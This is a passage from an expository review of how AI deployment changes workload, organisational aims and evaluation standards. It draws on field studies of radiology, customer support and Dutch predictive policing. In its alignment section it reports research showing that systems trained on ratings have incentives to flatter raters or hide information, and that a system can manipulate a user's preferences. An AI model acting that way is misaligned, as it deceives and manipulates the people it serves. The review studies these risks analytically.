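How far a target moves also depends on what the organisation counts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three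 months.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0 would mean not at all. As an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight in the standard formula:

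output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. A company that based its targets on commits would therefore demand far more from its reviewers and release staff than one that based them on releases. The low use of new apps may also be because customers need more time to find them.

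### Intensification without a target

Work can also intensify when no manager has asked for more. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that the company offered all its staff AI subscriptions but did not require them to use AI. Ye observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and some ran several AI agents at once while doing other work.

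In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school, Ye explained how such voluntary effort can become an obligation. People produce more because they can, expectations gradually adjust, and "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Higher expectations then push people to expand their work again. This adds a mechanism missing from Woods's account, in which leaders do most of the stretching. But the evidence comes from one technology company with no comparison group, and Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress.

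The Danish survey gives broader support. Of the chatbot users Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed, 85% said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Payroll records showed no effect of chatbot use on working hours, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%. But workers who move time to other tasks do not necessarily face higher targets. About 30% of users spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up, perhaps to do them better.

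### Evidence that workers keep some of the gain

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the gain for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in mid-2025 and found that AI reduced its users' working time by an average of 3.8%. The time users saved had practically no correlation with the change in their output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people took the gain mainly as leisure at work, because their output quotas were often "fixed or sticky".

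This is the clearest evidence against the law, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A correlation of zero shows that people who saved more time did not increase their output by more than others, but output could still have risen overall. The share of working time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The 3.8% time saving is about an hour and a half, so leisure accounts for only part of it. All these figures come from workers' own estimates. The explanation about quotas is plausible, but Suh and Oh's analysis does not compare workers with and without fixed quotas.

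*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoids some of these problems. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft's AI assistant for six months. Using the assistant in at least half of the weeks reduced time spent on email by 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Time in meetings and the number of documents written did not change significantly. The researchers could not see the content of the work, so the freed hours may have gone to tasks they did not measure. Managers had little opportunity to raise targets for whole teams, because the median participant had only one close colleague with the assistant.

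### When the law should fail

Stretching requires demand for more output and someone who can claim the freed time. The law of stretched systems should not hold where either is missing.

Demand for some tasks is capped. For example, a hospital cannot sort more letters than GPs send. But unless the cap covers a person's whole job, time saved on one task can go to the rest of the job. In Edinburgh, waits for routine appointments were long, so consultants had plenty of other work to fill any time that software saved them.

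Protected staffing works only if it protects the time available for each change. In the time budget, a guarantee of 40 reviewer hours would still let the time per change fall to 15 minutes. A guarantee of 30 minutes per change would prevent this, because the company would have to add reviewers or accept fewer changes. A workload limit, such as 80 changes a week for the same team, would also keep the average at 30 minutes. But managers could respond by assigning larger or more difficult changes, just as commanders in the Gulf War asked operators to work in more complex ways.

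These predictions follow from the law of stretched systems, and neither the Korean survey nor the Microsoft trial tests them. The law is hard to test as Woods states it. It sets no time limit for using up an improvement, so a defender can call any remaining slack temporary. More work, faster work and more complex work all count as stretching, so almost any change after deployment can seem to confirm the law. Woods calls his generalisations "law-like" because they describe patterns that observers have found repeatedly in real workplaces. On that basis, the law summarises cases and is a useful warning to anyone who expects AI to give staff more time.

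A testable version of the law would specify the measure, the period and the exceptions in advance. Suppose a tool cuts the time needed per case by a fifth, so the same staff could handle 25% more cases. The prediction might be that, within a year, cases per staff hour will rise by at least half that amount, or 12.5%, in departments with no limit on workload, and will barely rise in departments with a strict limit. The prediction would be wrong if staff in the departments without a limit still had most of the saved time as slack after a year.

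## Whether organisations change their aims once a system is in use

A hospital can raise its sorting target every year and still have its original aim of treating patients well. A change in the aim itself is harder to show, partly because managers tend to call both new aims and new targets "new priorities". Researchers who have watched organisations adopt new technology describe three outcomes. The organisation may keep its aims and fit the system to them, revise its aims deliberately, or drift into pursuing a measure instead of the aim it stood for.

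### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished two responses to a disappointing result. In *single-loop learning*, people change what they do to meet their existing standard. In *double-loop learning*, they also question the standard and the goals behind it. The usual illustration is a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Switching on the heating when the room gets colder than that is single-loop learning. Someone who asks whether the room needs to be at 20 degrees has begun double-loop learning.

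Suppose the hospital finds that letters take three days to sort, when its limit is two. If it trains more clerks, it has changed only its method. If its managers ask whether two days is the right limit for every kind of letter, they are questioning the standard, but they may still have the same aim of treating patients well. A limit of one day for suspected cancer and five days for everything else might serve that aim better.

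Double-loop learning suggests that an organisation has changed more than its method, but it does not prove that the aim has changed. To tell, we also have to ask whether the organisation still justifies the new standard by the old aim. For example, a hospital that sped up its sorting to sell the service to other hospitals would have a new aim of earning income.

What people say about their organisation's aims can mislead. Argyris and Schön contrasted the theories people say they follow with those their behaviour implies. Orlikowski and Hofman, in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, see a similar gap when organisations adopt technology, because managers think of change as following a plan but in practice respond to events as they arise. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, likewise argues that everyday practice only partly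 reflects management's rules. A new mission statement is therefore weak evidence of a new aim, and what the organisation gives up when two aims conflict is better evidence.

### Keeping the aim while the work changes

The best-known study of how one technology can affect similar organisations differently is Stephen Barley's, published in 1986. He observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals before their computed tomography (CT) scanners arrived, and for nearly nine months after the scanners came into use. CT scanners build images of the inside of the body from X-rays. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells his findings in detail.

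The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists with CT experience, and transferred two technologists without it. By the end of the third week, the radiologist and the technologists were beginning to solve problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to take turns in the scanning area. Technologists discreetly taught the radiologists, and some radiologists asked technologists what a scan showed. The radiologists feared making a serious mistake and became hostile. They eventually withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions about scanning.

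The other hospital, Urban, relied on an experienced doctor from outside, one of its own radiologists who had kept up with the research, and eight technologists trained in other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders, usually without reasons, and sometimes contradicted themselves. The technologists saw no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The doctors took these questions as a sign that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors stayed out of the scanning area to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions. Two weeks later the doctors took over again. The technologists gained more discretion only after the hospital moved four of them elsewhere and brought in radiologists who were new to CT.

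Barley concluded that decisions had become more decentralised at Suburban than at Urban. Hunter (2010) re-analysed the data in *Same technology, different outcome?*, fitting a curve where Barley had fitted a straight line and making two other changes to the statistics. Under these assumptions, the departments did not differ in how fast they decentralised or in how many phases they went through. Barley's result is fragile because it depends on such choices and compares only two departments. His observations of how doctors and technologists treated each other do not depend on the regression.

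Neither department seems to have changed its aim. Both used the scanner to diagnose patients, and the dispute was about who decided how to scan them. Black and colleagues explain what happened by the relative expertise of doctors and technologists. In the simulation they built from Barley's data, a hospital benefits soonest when the two groups' expertise in operating the scanner is balanced. The simulation makes Barley's explanation more precise, but data from two hospitals are not enough to test it. If the explanation is right, authority can move without anyone intending it. At the hospital that sorts referrals with software, booking clerks might come to decide which letters a consultant sees if they understand the software's mistakes better than the consultants do.

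On a more sceptical view, computing mainly strengthens the people who already set an organisation's goals. Leonardi and Barley (2008) discuss a forerunner of this view, Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that technology would inevitably deskill workers because managers wanted to separate the planning of work from its execution. Suburban is a counterexample to the simplest version, since the doctors had more authority than the technologists and still lost control of routine scanning. However, the technologists gained control only over methods, not over what the department was for, so the sceptical view may still be right about aims.

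A large American insurer is a plainer case of continuity. Vendors and commentators promoted Lotus Notes, an early program for sharing documents and discussions, as a way to increase collaboration. Vandenbosch and Ginzberg (1996), in *Lotus Notes and Collaboration*, studied the insurer after it had installed the program for all its professional staff. Almost everyone was pleased with it, but the researchers found no evidence that people collaborated more. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an organisation has adopted the purpose a product was promoted for.

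Organisations that keep their aims still have to adjust. People alter the technology and their work to suit each other, a process that Leonard-Barton (1988), in *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization*, called mutual adaptation. The term suggests that the two will eventually fit. Whyte (2010), in *Taking time to understand*, a study of digital visualisation tools in construction, objects that the idea does not explain why some technologies remain a bad fit or become a worse one. Whyte points to unequal power and to groups with different priorities. On this account, a poor fit can persist because the people who suffer from it lack the power to change it.

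Adaptation may also stop early. *Windows of Opportunity* found that users in three manufacturing and service organisations explored and modified new technology for only a fairly short time after installation, before routine set in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* adds that users' efforts fall sharply after the first few months and later return in bursts, when people turn to unresolved problems or new challenges. If so, an organisation may keep choices from its first weeks for years. For example, a weekly count that a manager requested as a stopgap could become one of the measures the department uses to judge itself.

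### Revising what counts as good work

The main evidence that change can continue for years comes from Zeta, the pseudonym of an American software company with about 1,000 employees. In 1992 its customer support department built a system in Lotus Notes to track customers' calls. For *Evolving with Notes* (1995), Orlikowski returned two years later, conducted 37 interviews, sat with support specialists while they took calls, and examined the system's records. She developed the findings in a better-known article, *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* (1996), where she argues that organisations can transform themselves through small adjustments people make as they work.

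Zeta's original purpose was modest. A manager recalled that "the goal was to replace Inform and provide more value." Inform, the old database, was slow to search, and one manager estimated that about half of calls were never entered in it. The company planned two changes from the start. Specialists would record every step they took to solve a problem, instead of little more than the problem and the answer, and managers would use these records to follow the work and allocate staff.

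Further changes followed that nobody had planned. Specialists began offering help on colleagues' calls without being asked, and the department set up new roles to share out the work. As the database grew from about 4,000 records to 35,000, it became useful for training. Specialists estimated they could resolve 35% to 75% of calls just by searching it. The department later linked the system to overseas offices and to the teams that developed the products.

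Managers also changed how they judged specialists. Good work had meant solving customers' problems, but now it also included documenting the solution well enough for a colleague to reuse it or take over the call. Managers read the records to see how people approached problems and whether they helped one another. Because the standard itself changed, this went beyond what Argyris and Schön call single-loop learning.

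The department's aim probably stayed the same. Its mission was to give technical support by telephone, and managers valued documentation because it helped specialists do that. Some of their interest in documentation seems to reflect a need that existed before the new system, when managers had to walk around the office asking whether anyone had spoken to a particular client. They presumably already wanted a record of such conversations.

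Orlikowski and Hofman use Zeta to distinguish three kinds of change: those that managers anticipate, those that emerge in the course of the work, and those that managers introduce in response to an unexpected opportunity or breakdown. They compare this with traditional navigation in the Truk islands of the Pacific. A European navigator plots a course and tries to stay on it, while a Trukese navigator starts with an objective and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. The Trukese navigator improvises the route but keeps the destination, so Orlikowski and Hofman assume a fixed objective even in their account of open-ended change.

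The Dutch police made a clearer attempt to revise their aims when they introduced the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2013 to predict where and when crimes were likely. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, report that the police wanted to schedule officers more efficiently, replace "gut feeling" with decisions based on data, and move from reacting to crimes towards preventing them. This last aim was a deliberate change of priorities, although preventing crime was surely not new to the police.

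CAS was part of a policy of "intelligence led policing" that the Dutch police had begun in 2008, five years before the system arrived. The change of priorities came first and was one of the reasons for building the system. An observer who compared only the police of 2007 with the police of 2018 might wrongly conclude that the system had changed the priorities. Whether an organisation is entitled to revise its aims, and which aims should then be used to judge the system, are separate questions.

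### Reversals in customer service

Companies sometimes replace customer-service staff with a chatbot and later bring people back. A company that announces it has rediscovered the value of human service may have learned that the chatbot was worse than it expected, rather than changed its aim.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 customer enquiries a month, and its staff handle them for £5 each. A chatbot costs £1 per enquiry, but if it fails, a member of staff has to take over at a cost of £8, because the customer is annoyed and has to explain the problem again. If the company uses the chatbot, its monthly bill depends on the share of enquiries the chatbot resolves.

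| Enquiries the chatbot resolves | Monthly cost with the chatbot | Monthly cost with staff only |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as the company forecast | £260,000 | £500,000 |
| 60% | £420,000 | £500,000 |
| 50% | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| 40% | £580,000 | £500,000 |

If the chatbot resolves 40%, a company that cared only about cost would bring back its staff. It would have changed its view of the chatbot but not its aim. If the chatbot resolves 60% and the company still brings back its staff, it is paying an extra £80,000 a month for something other than savings, perhaps better service or a way of avoiding a dispute with a union.

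Even a company that pays extra for better service may not have a new aim. It may always have wanted satisfied customers and wrongly assumed that the chatbot would satisfy them. The test is again whether the managers would have bought the system at the time if they had known how many customers it would annoy. If they would have refused, their aims have stayed the same. If they would have bought it anyway, but now think the savings were not worth the complaints, their priorities have changed.

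The original business case is the best evidence of whether a company's aims changed. If it included both a savings forecast and a minimum level of customer satisfaction, that would suggest the company had both aims from the start. If it covered only savings, the evidence would be more ambiguous, because the managers might have taken good service for granted. The company's later public statements are less reliable than the business case, since announcing a renewed commitment to customers is more flattering than admitting a bad forecast.

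Research on how people learn about AI gives some reason to expect that organisations change their forecasts more often than their aims. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who had helped organisations introduce AI. They said people became more realistic about a system after running into its limits themselves, and also came to trust it more, mainly when colleagues supported them. Seven interviews cannot show how common this is, and the experts were describing how organisations adopt AI, not why some of them reverse course. But the pattern would explain how a company could replace too many people with a chatbot, then settle on a mixture of chatbot and staff, without changing its aims.

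Outside pressure can produce the same reversal. If a court or regulator requires the company to let customers speak to a person, it has to rehire staff whatever it thinks of the chatbot. If the pressure disappears and the company immediately goes back to the chatbot, it probably hasn't changed its aims or its opinion of the system.

### When a measure displaces an aim

An aim can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials in a bureaucracy come to treat its rules as ends in themselves. The organisation makes the rules for a purpose, then trains its officials to follow them and rewards those who do. Eventually the officials apply a rule even where it defeats its purpose. Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, and it can happen with measures as well as rules.

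Goal displacement is a change in what people care about, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the measure they use. For example, a hospital's average sorting time might stop indicating good care because staff rush. If the managers drop the measure as soon as they notice, their aim has not changed. But if a consultant shows them that faster sorting is causing more missed cancers and they reply that sorting times have never been better, they are now treating the measure as the aim.

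AI systems could encourage this because they make some things much easier to measure than others. A sorting system records the time of every decision automatically, whereas finding out whether patients received good care may take months of follow-up. Managers who receive a new figure every morning are likely to discuss it, and staff notice what managers discuss. Speed can then get most of the attention without anyone arguing that it matters more than care.

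Zeta met several of the conditions for displacement. Managers could see each specialist's calls and judged specialists partly on their written records. Specialists knew others could read what they wrote, and some chose their words carefully to avoid offending anyone. A few worried about surveillance. If managers had judged people on the records alone, specialists might have put more effort into looking thorough than into helping customers.

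Managers seem to have avoided this by also using other evidence. They listened to specialists on conference calls and watched how they dealt with colleagues in meetings. Senior specialists also read the records and corrected mistakes, which kept attention on whether an answer was right. Specialists mostly described documentation as useful, because it reminded them what they had tried and saved their colleagues from repeating it.

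The risk was greater among newer staff. Senior specialists wanted their juniors to test an answer from the database or check that it had worked in several earlier cases. Juniors increasingly just passed on whatever they found, because they were taking more calls and had to respond quickly. When a server failure made the database unsearchable for two days, some of them did not know what to do. Orlikowski explains that support work had become defined in terms of using the system, so they knew no other way to do it. This is close to displacement, because the juniors relied too much on what was supposed to be one way of solving problems, but they had not abandoned the aim of solving them.

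### Predictive policing as a test of goal displacement

The Dutch police used a system called CAS, which divided the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and predicted the chance of a crime in each. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) explains that the developers trained CAS on crimes that people report in large numbers, such as burglary, car theft and robbery, because a learning algorithm needs a lot of data. Displacement might begin this way, because officers who patrol according to the predictions may spend more time on the crimes that are easiest to predict and less on those that victims rarely report.

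Waardenburg and two colleagues studied a police force in a large Dutch city. Their 2018 account draws on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews, and by the end of the fieldwork in 2019 the totals were 565 hours and 33 interviews. The researchers focused on the intelligence officers, whom the police had appointed to explain the system's predictions to their colleagues. Managers expected these officers to add some context to the output and otherwise stay in the background.

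The output needed a lot of work before officers could use it. The map sometimes showed whole districts as hotspots, and it predicted thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed. The intelligence officers could not tell which variables had produced a prediction. They therefore chose a few hotspots themselves, added suspects from other databases, and condensed everything into a single slide for officers starting a shift.

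An intelligence officer once had to choose between two hotspots that came up regularly and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought officers would get bored with the same places and would take the predictions more seriously if they varied. Their wish to get officers to use the system influenced where officers went, separately from any estimate of where they could prevent the most crime.

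The intelligence officers' influence grew. By the end of the first year of observation, a commander had to meet one of them every morning before briefing the team. Local officers had drawn up their own task lists for their neighbourhoods, but managers took over this job and relied mainly on the intelligence officers for advice. When some officers objected at a briefing that a suspect was a much more serious criminal than the prediction implied, the commander ended the discussion by saying that the intelligence department must have had a reason for including him.

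Waardenburg and colleagues present this as a change in occupations and do not claim it shows goal displacement. The choice of hotspots comes closest to goal displacement, because two officers put the system's acceptance ahead of its predictions. Some patrol officers also came to feel their work was more valuable when they followed the system's advice. One said he felt useless just driving around without seeing anything.

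However, the same officer said he followed the predictions because he wanted to catch thieves or at least prevent crime. He still had the original aim and believed that the system would help him achieve it. The intelligence officers also questioned the predictions. They sometimes advised ignoring a type of crime because it was too unpredictable to do anything about, and near the end of the fieldwork Waardenburg saw them collectively emphasise the need to replace predictions. They were willing to replace a measure that seemed unhelpful, so it had not displaced their aim.

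To demonstrate displacement, the researchers would have needed to compare what officers did with what the officers knew about crime in the area. For example, it would have been displacement if local officers had reported a rise in domestic violence and commanders had kept sending patrols to burglary hotspots because the map showed them. The published accounts focus on the work of interpreting predictions and do not include such a comparison. They also do not establish whether CAS reduced crime.

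The police's second purpose was to make decisions more objective. Decisions still depended on opinion, because the intelligence officers' judgement largely replaced that of local officers. But patrol officers saw a tidy slide and assumed that it came from an algorithm too complex for them to question. Some began to regard local officers' knowledge as subjective by comparison. The police kept objectivity as an aim and believed that they were achieving it.

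An organisation could make displacement more likely by setting a target for use of the system. Suppose a company requires every employee to use an AI assistant 20 times a week. Frequent use might be a reasonable sign that people are learning to work with it. But an employee can meet the target by asking for summaries that nobody needs, and a manager who sees usage rising may report that the company's AI programme is succeeding. The target has displaced the aim if the manager keeps enforcing it after learning that the summaries are useless, rather than dropping it as a poor measure.

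### Separating deployment from other causes

In each of these field studies, something else changed at about the same time as the technology. Suburban's technologists gained control after inexperienced doctors arrived, and Urban's gained some discretion after a similar change of staff. Both changes required the scanner, but the new colleagues were the immediate trigger. At Zeta, the support department grew from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50 in 1994, while the company brought out new products and acquired others. One specialist thought written records had become more important because the department had grown. A department of 50 might well have demanded better documentation even if it had never bought Lotus Notes.

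The studies are good evidence about mechanisms, because the researchers watched people respond to the technology and asked for their reasons. They are much weaker evidence that deployment caused an organisation's aims to change, because none compares the organisation with a similar one that did not adopt the system, and the researchers were mostly studying work and authority, not aims. In commercial companies, the cause of a change in aims is also hard to isolate, because a new chief executive may arrive with new aims and buy an AI system to pursue them, while competitors and new laws push the company in the same direction.

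Recent research has done little to show whether organisations change their aims once a system is in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, 33 of them published between 2023 and 2026. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode of people working with a system. Studies that observe a single episode cannot detect a change that takes months or years. The review covers individuals and groups, so it does not establish how many studies have followed an organisation's aims.

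Researchers could have used the gradual spread of CAS to study this question better. The system began in one police district in 2013, had reached more than 90 stations by the end of 2017, and later spread across the country. All the stations belonged to the same national force and were under the same laws. Researchers could have collected each station's written priorities every year and checked whether they changed soon after CAS arrived, compared with stations still waiting for it. CAS would be a much stronger candidate for the cause if burglary became a higher priority at each station only after the system arrived there, while a rise at every station in the same year would more likely be due to a national policy.

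The comparison would still have weaknesses. Stations that were keen on prevention might have volunteered first, so researchers would need several years of earlier records to see whether those stations' priorities were already changing. They would also have to record changes of local commander. A list of priorities shows only what a station says it wants, so the researchers would also need patrol records, especially from shifts when a predicted burglary and an unpredicted emergency competed for the same officers.

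## Whether a system should be judged by the goals held before or after it arrived

People who use a system come to care more about some things and less about others, though field studies have not established that deployment changes an organisation's aims. So an evaluation can give opposite results depending on when the organisation asks people what they want.

Suppose two hospitals install the same software for sorting referrals. It scores 9 out of 10 for speed but 2 for the reasons it gives to GPs. The consultants who used to do the work scored 3 for speed and 9 for reasons. At Hospital A, staff and GPs originally put 70% of the weight on reasons and 30% on speed. After a year with the software, they put 20% on reasons and 80% on speed. At Hospital B, the weights move in the opposite direction.

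| | Software, by earlier goals | Software, by later goals | Consultants, by earlier goals | Consultants, by later goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4.1 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Hospital B | 7.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The earlier goals imply that Hospital A should remove the software and Hospital B should keep it, and the later goals imply the reverse. Neither set of goals is a reliable standard, because it matters why people changed their minds. If Hospital B's GPs came to value reasons after finding that reasons helped them catch wrong decisions, judging by the earlier goals would ignore what they had learned. If Hospital A's GPs stopped asking for reasons only because nobody answered them, judging by the later goals would reward the hospital for ignoring them.

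Using both sets of goals doesn't solve the problem. If the software has to beat the consultants on both sets, it fails at both hospitals, and a standard that people now think is mistaken can always rule it out. If the hospitals average the two scores, the software gets 5.85 and the consultants 5.7 at each hospital, so both would keep the software whether their GPs had learned something or merely given up.

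### Preferences that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which never changes, scores the step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

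In their extension, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change the person as well as the world, so the model needs the probability of each combination of the two:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Performative prediction allows a model to shift the data while the measure of success stays fixed. Here the measure of success can shift too.

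In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally scores each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Ten showings total −1,000 by Bob's original preferences and +1,000 by his new ones. If each showing is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

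They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock the person in, and can still reward influence |
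| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, provided that the system leaves the course of preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
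| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble the riskier objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks is similar to optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is similar to optimising final reward, which gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter the raters or hide information from them.

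Under initial reward, the system gains nothing by changing the preferences it is judged by. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the system will work to keep him one. The objective can even push someone away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though he now scores every step at −10.

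Changing how far ahead the system plans does not remove the problem either. Under real-time reward, converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, so a shorter plan would protect him. For simple cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough plan will always make the switch worthwhile if the average reward after it can exceed the best available without it by some fixed margin. But short plans favour clickbait, which gets an immediate click at the expense of the user's later trust. Organisations face a similar choice when they time an evaluation. A survey in the first week records people's irritation with unfamiliar software, while one after a year records expectations the software has helped to form.

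ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. A policy π qualifies only if every reachable set of preferences rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. The designer then picks a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy is better under one θ without being worse under another. This is stricter than requiring a policy to be acceptable under both the earlier and the later goals, because it also counts preferences that people could have acquired but never did. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

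Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. If we replace the conspiracy theories with physiotherapy that Bob hates at first and later values, the scores could be identical, yet many people would approve of the influence. An evaluator therefore needs to know what happened to Bob as well as how he scores it.

The model is also hard to apply to an organisation. It needs a clear definition of "doing nothing", but a hospital without the software might have kept its old arrangements or hired two more consultants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could stand for a group's combined preferences, but these can change without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of a hospital's 100 referring GPs like the software, and 30 of the other 40 start sending their patients elsewhere, approval among its referring GPs rises from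 60% to 86%.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD is too conservative to be useful and that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. They also separate the AI's actions from how designers and institutions present them, so a hospital would be answerable for hiding the reason for a decision even if the software had provided it.

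One of Kanwal and Tran's limits, reflective endorsement, allows the system to follow a policy only if the person, looking back with their final preferences, would not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, since a fully converted Bob would be delighted. Kanwal and Tran therefore have to rely mainly on their separate limit on manipulation in such cases, and someone still has to decide how much dissatisfaction or manipulation is too much.

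### When technology changes moral standards

Sometimes a whole society's standards change along with a technology. Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology’s ‘soft’ impacts*, calls this *technomoral change*. His main example is contraception. By the dominant standards of the 1950s, the pill was suspect because it let women ignore the rules of chastity without risking pregnancy and undermined the supposedly natural hierarchy between the sexes. Pessimists correctly predicted that women would break away from those rules. But many people now regard the result as emancipation, so that outcome no longer counts against the pill.

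Swierstra warns against both *moral presentism*, which favours today's standards and so assumes that later generations will have nothing to teach us, and *moral futurism*, which favours future standards and so assumes that those generations will have forgotten nothing that we can see now. He rejects the search for timeless principles to settle the matter, and recommends writing detailed scenarios of life with a technology so that people can weigh present standards against possible future ones.

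The example of the pill favours trusting later standards because most of Swierstra's readers already hold them. People who have grown used to constant surveillance may also find their earlier objections quaint, but that would be poor evidence that the objections were wrong. Scenarios can help an organisation anticipate such changes, but they do not show whether it should judge by the earlier or the later standards.

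New abilities can also create new duties. Once software can sort a letter within an hour, a two-day wait that everyone used to accept may look negligent.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a fixed statement of values will not fit the situations that an AI system itself creates. It claims that retraining on new preference data does not help, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. Suppose a hospital has always promised patients that "a consultant has reviewed your letter". Once consultants spend two seconds approving the software's choice, the sentence may still be true, but it no longer gives patients the same assurance. The hospital has to decide what "reviewed" now requires before it can apply its earlier standard. The claim about retraining seems too strong, however, because people eventually find words for new situations. GPs might soon start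 asking whether a consultant read the letter or only clicked to approve the software's choice.

These difficulties are smaller for plain physical harm. Swierstra contrasts "soft" effects, such as changes in friendship or sexual morality, with "hard" ones that people can measure, agree are harmful and trace directly to the technology. A missed cancer is bad by both Hospital A's earlier goals and its later ones, so the hospital can reject software that misses more cancers without a theory of moral change. But the level of risk people tolerate can still change, and the boundary between hard and soft effects also moves. Swierstra notes that sustainability, which engineers once hardly noticed, has become a firm criterion.

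### Choices without a correct technical answer

People who want different things at the same time face a related problem. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with Rekognition, an Amazon service that can search collections of photographs for a face. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with public arrest photos. Of the members it wrongly matched, a disproportionate 40% were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a high-risk task, which led to many false matches.

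Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides meant different things by protecting people. Amazon meant providing a service that worked as agreed with its customers, while the ACLU meant protecting anyone whose face the police might search for. More tests could measure the number of false matches at each threshold, but they could not determine whose protection should come first. The sides could also disagree about whether engineers should adapt the tool to cities or cities should reform their institutions to suit it. Some critics think that almost no use of facial recognition is acceptable.

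In an expanded version with the same title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) trace such disputes to three philosophical views of vagueness. The usual example of vagueness is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time until it is no longer a heap.

- *Epistemicism* holds that an exact boundary exists, even if nobody knows where it is. Developers who think of safety this way collect more data on what people prefer.
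- *Ontic incomparabilism* holds that the world contains no such boundary to discover. Its counterpart in ethics is the view that no single scheme can rank all human values, and people who hold it tend to favour refusing a system outright.
- *Semantic indeterminism* holds that each community sets the boundary through its own use of the word. Developers who take this view look for agreed measures of fair outcomes.

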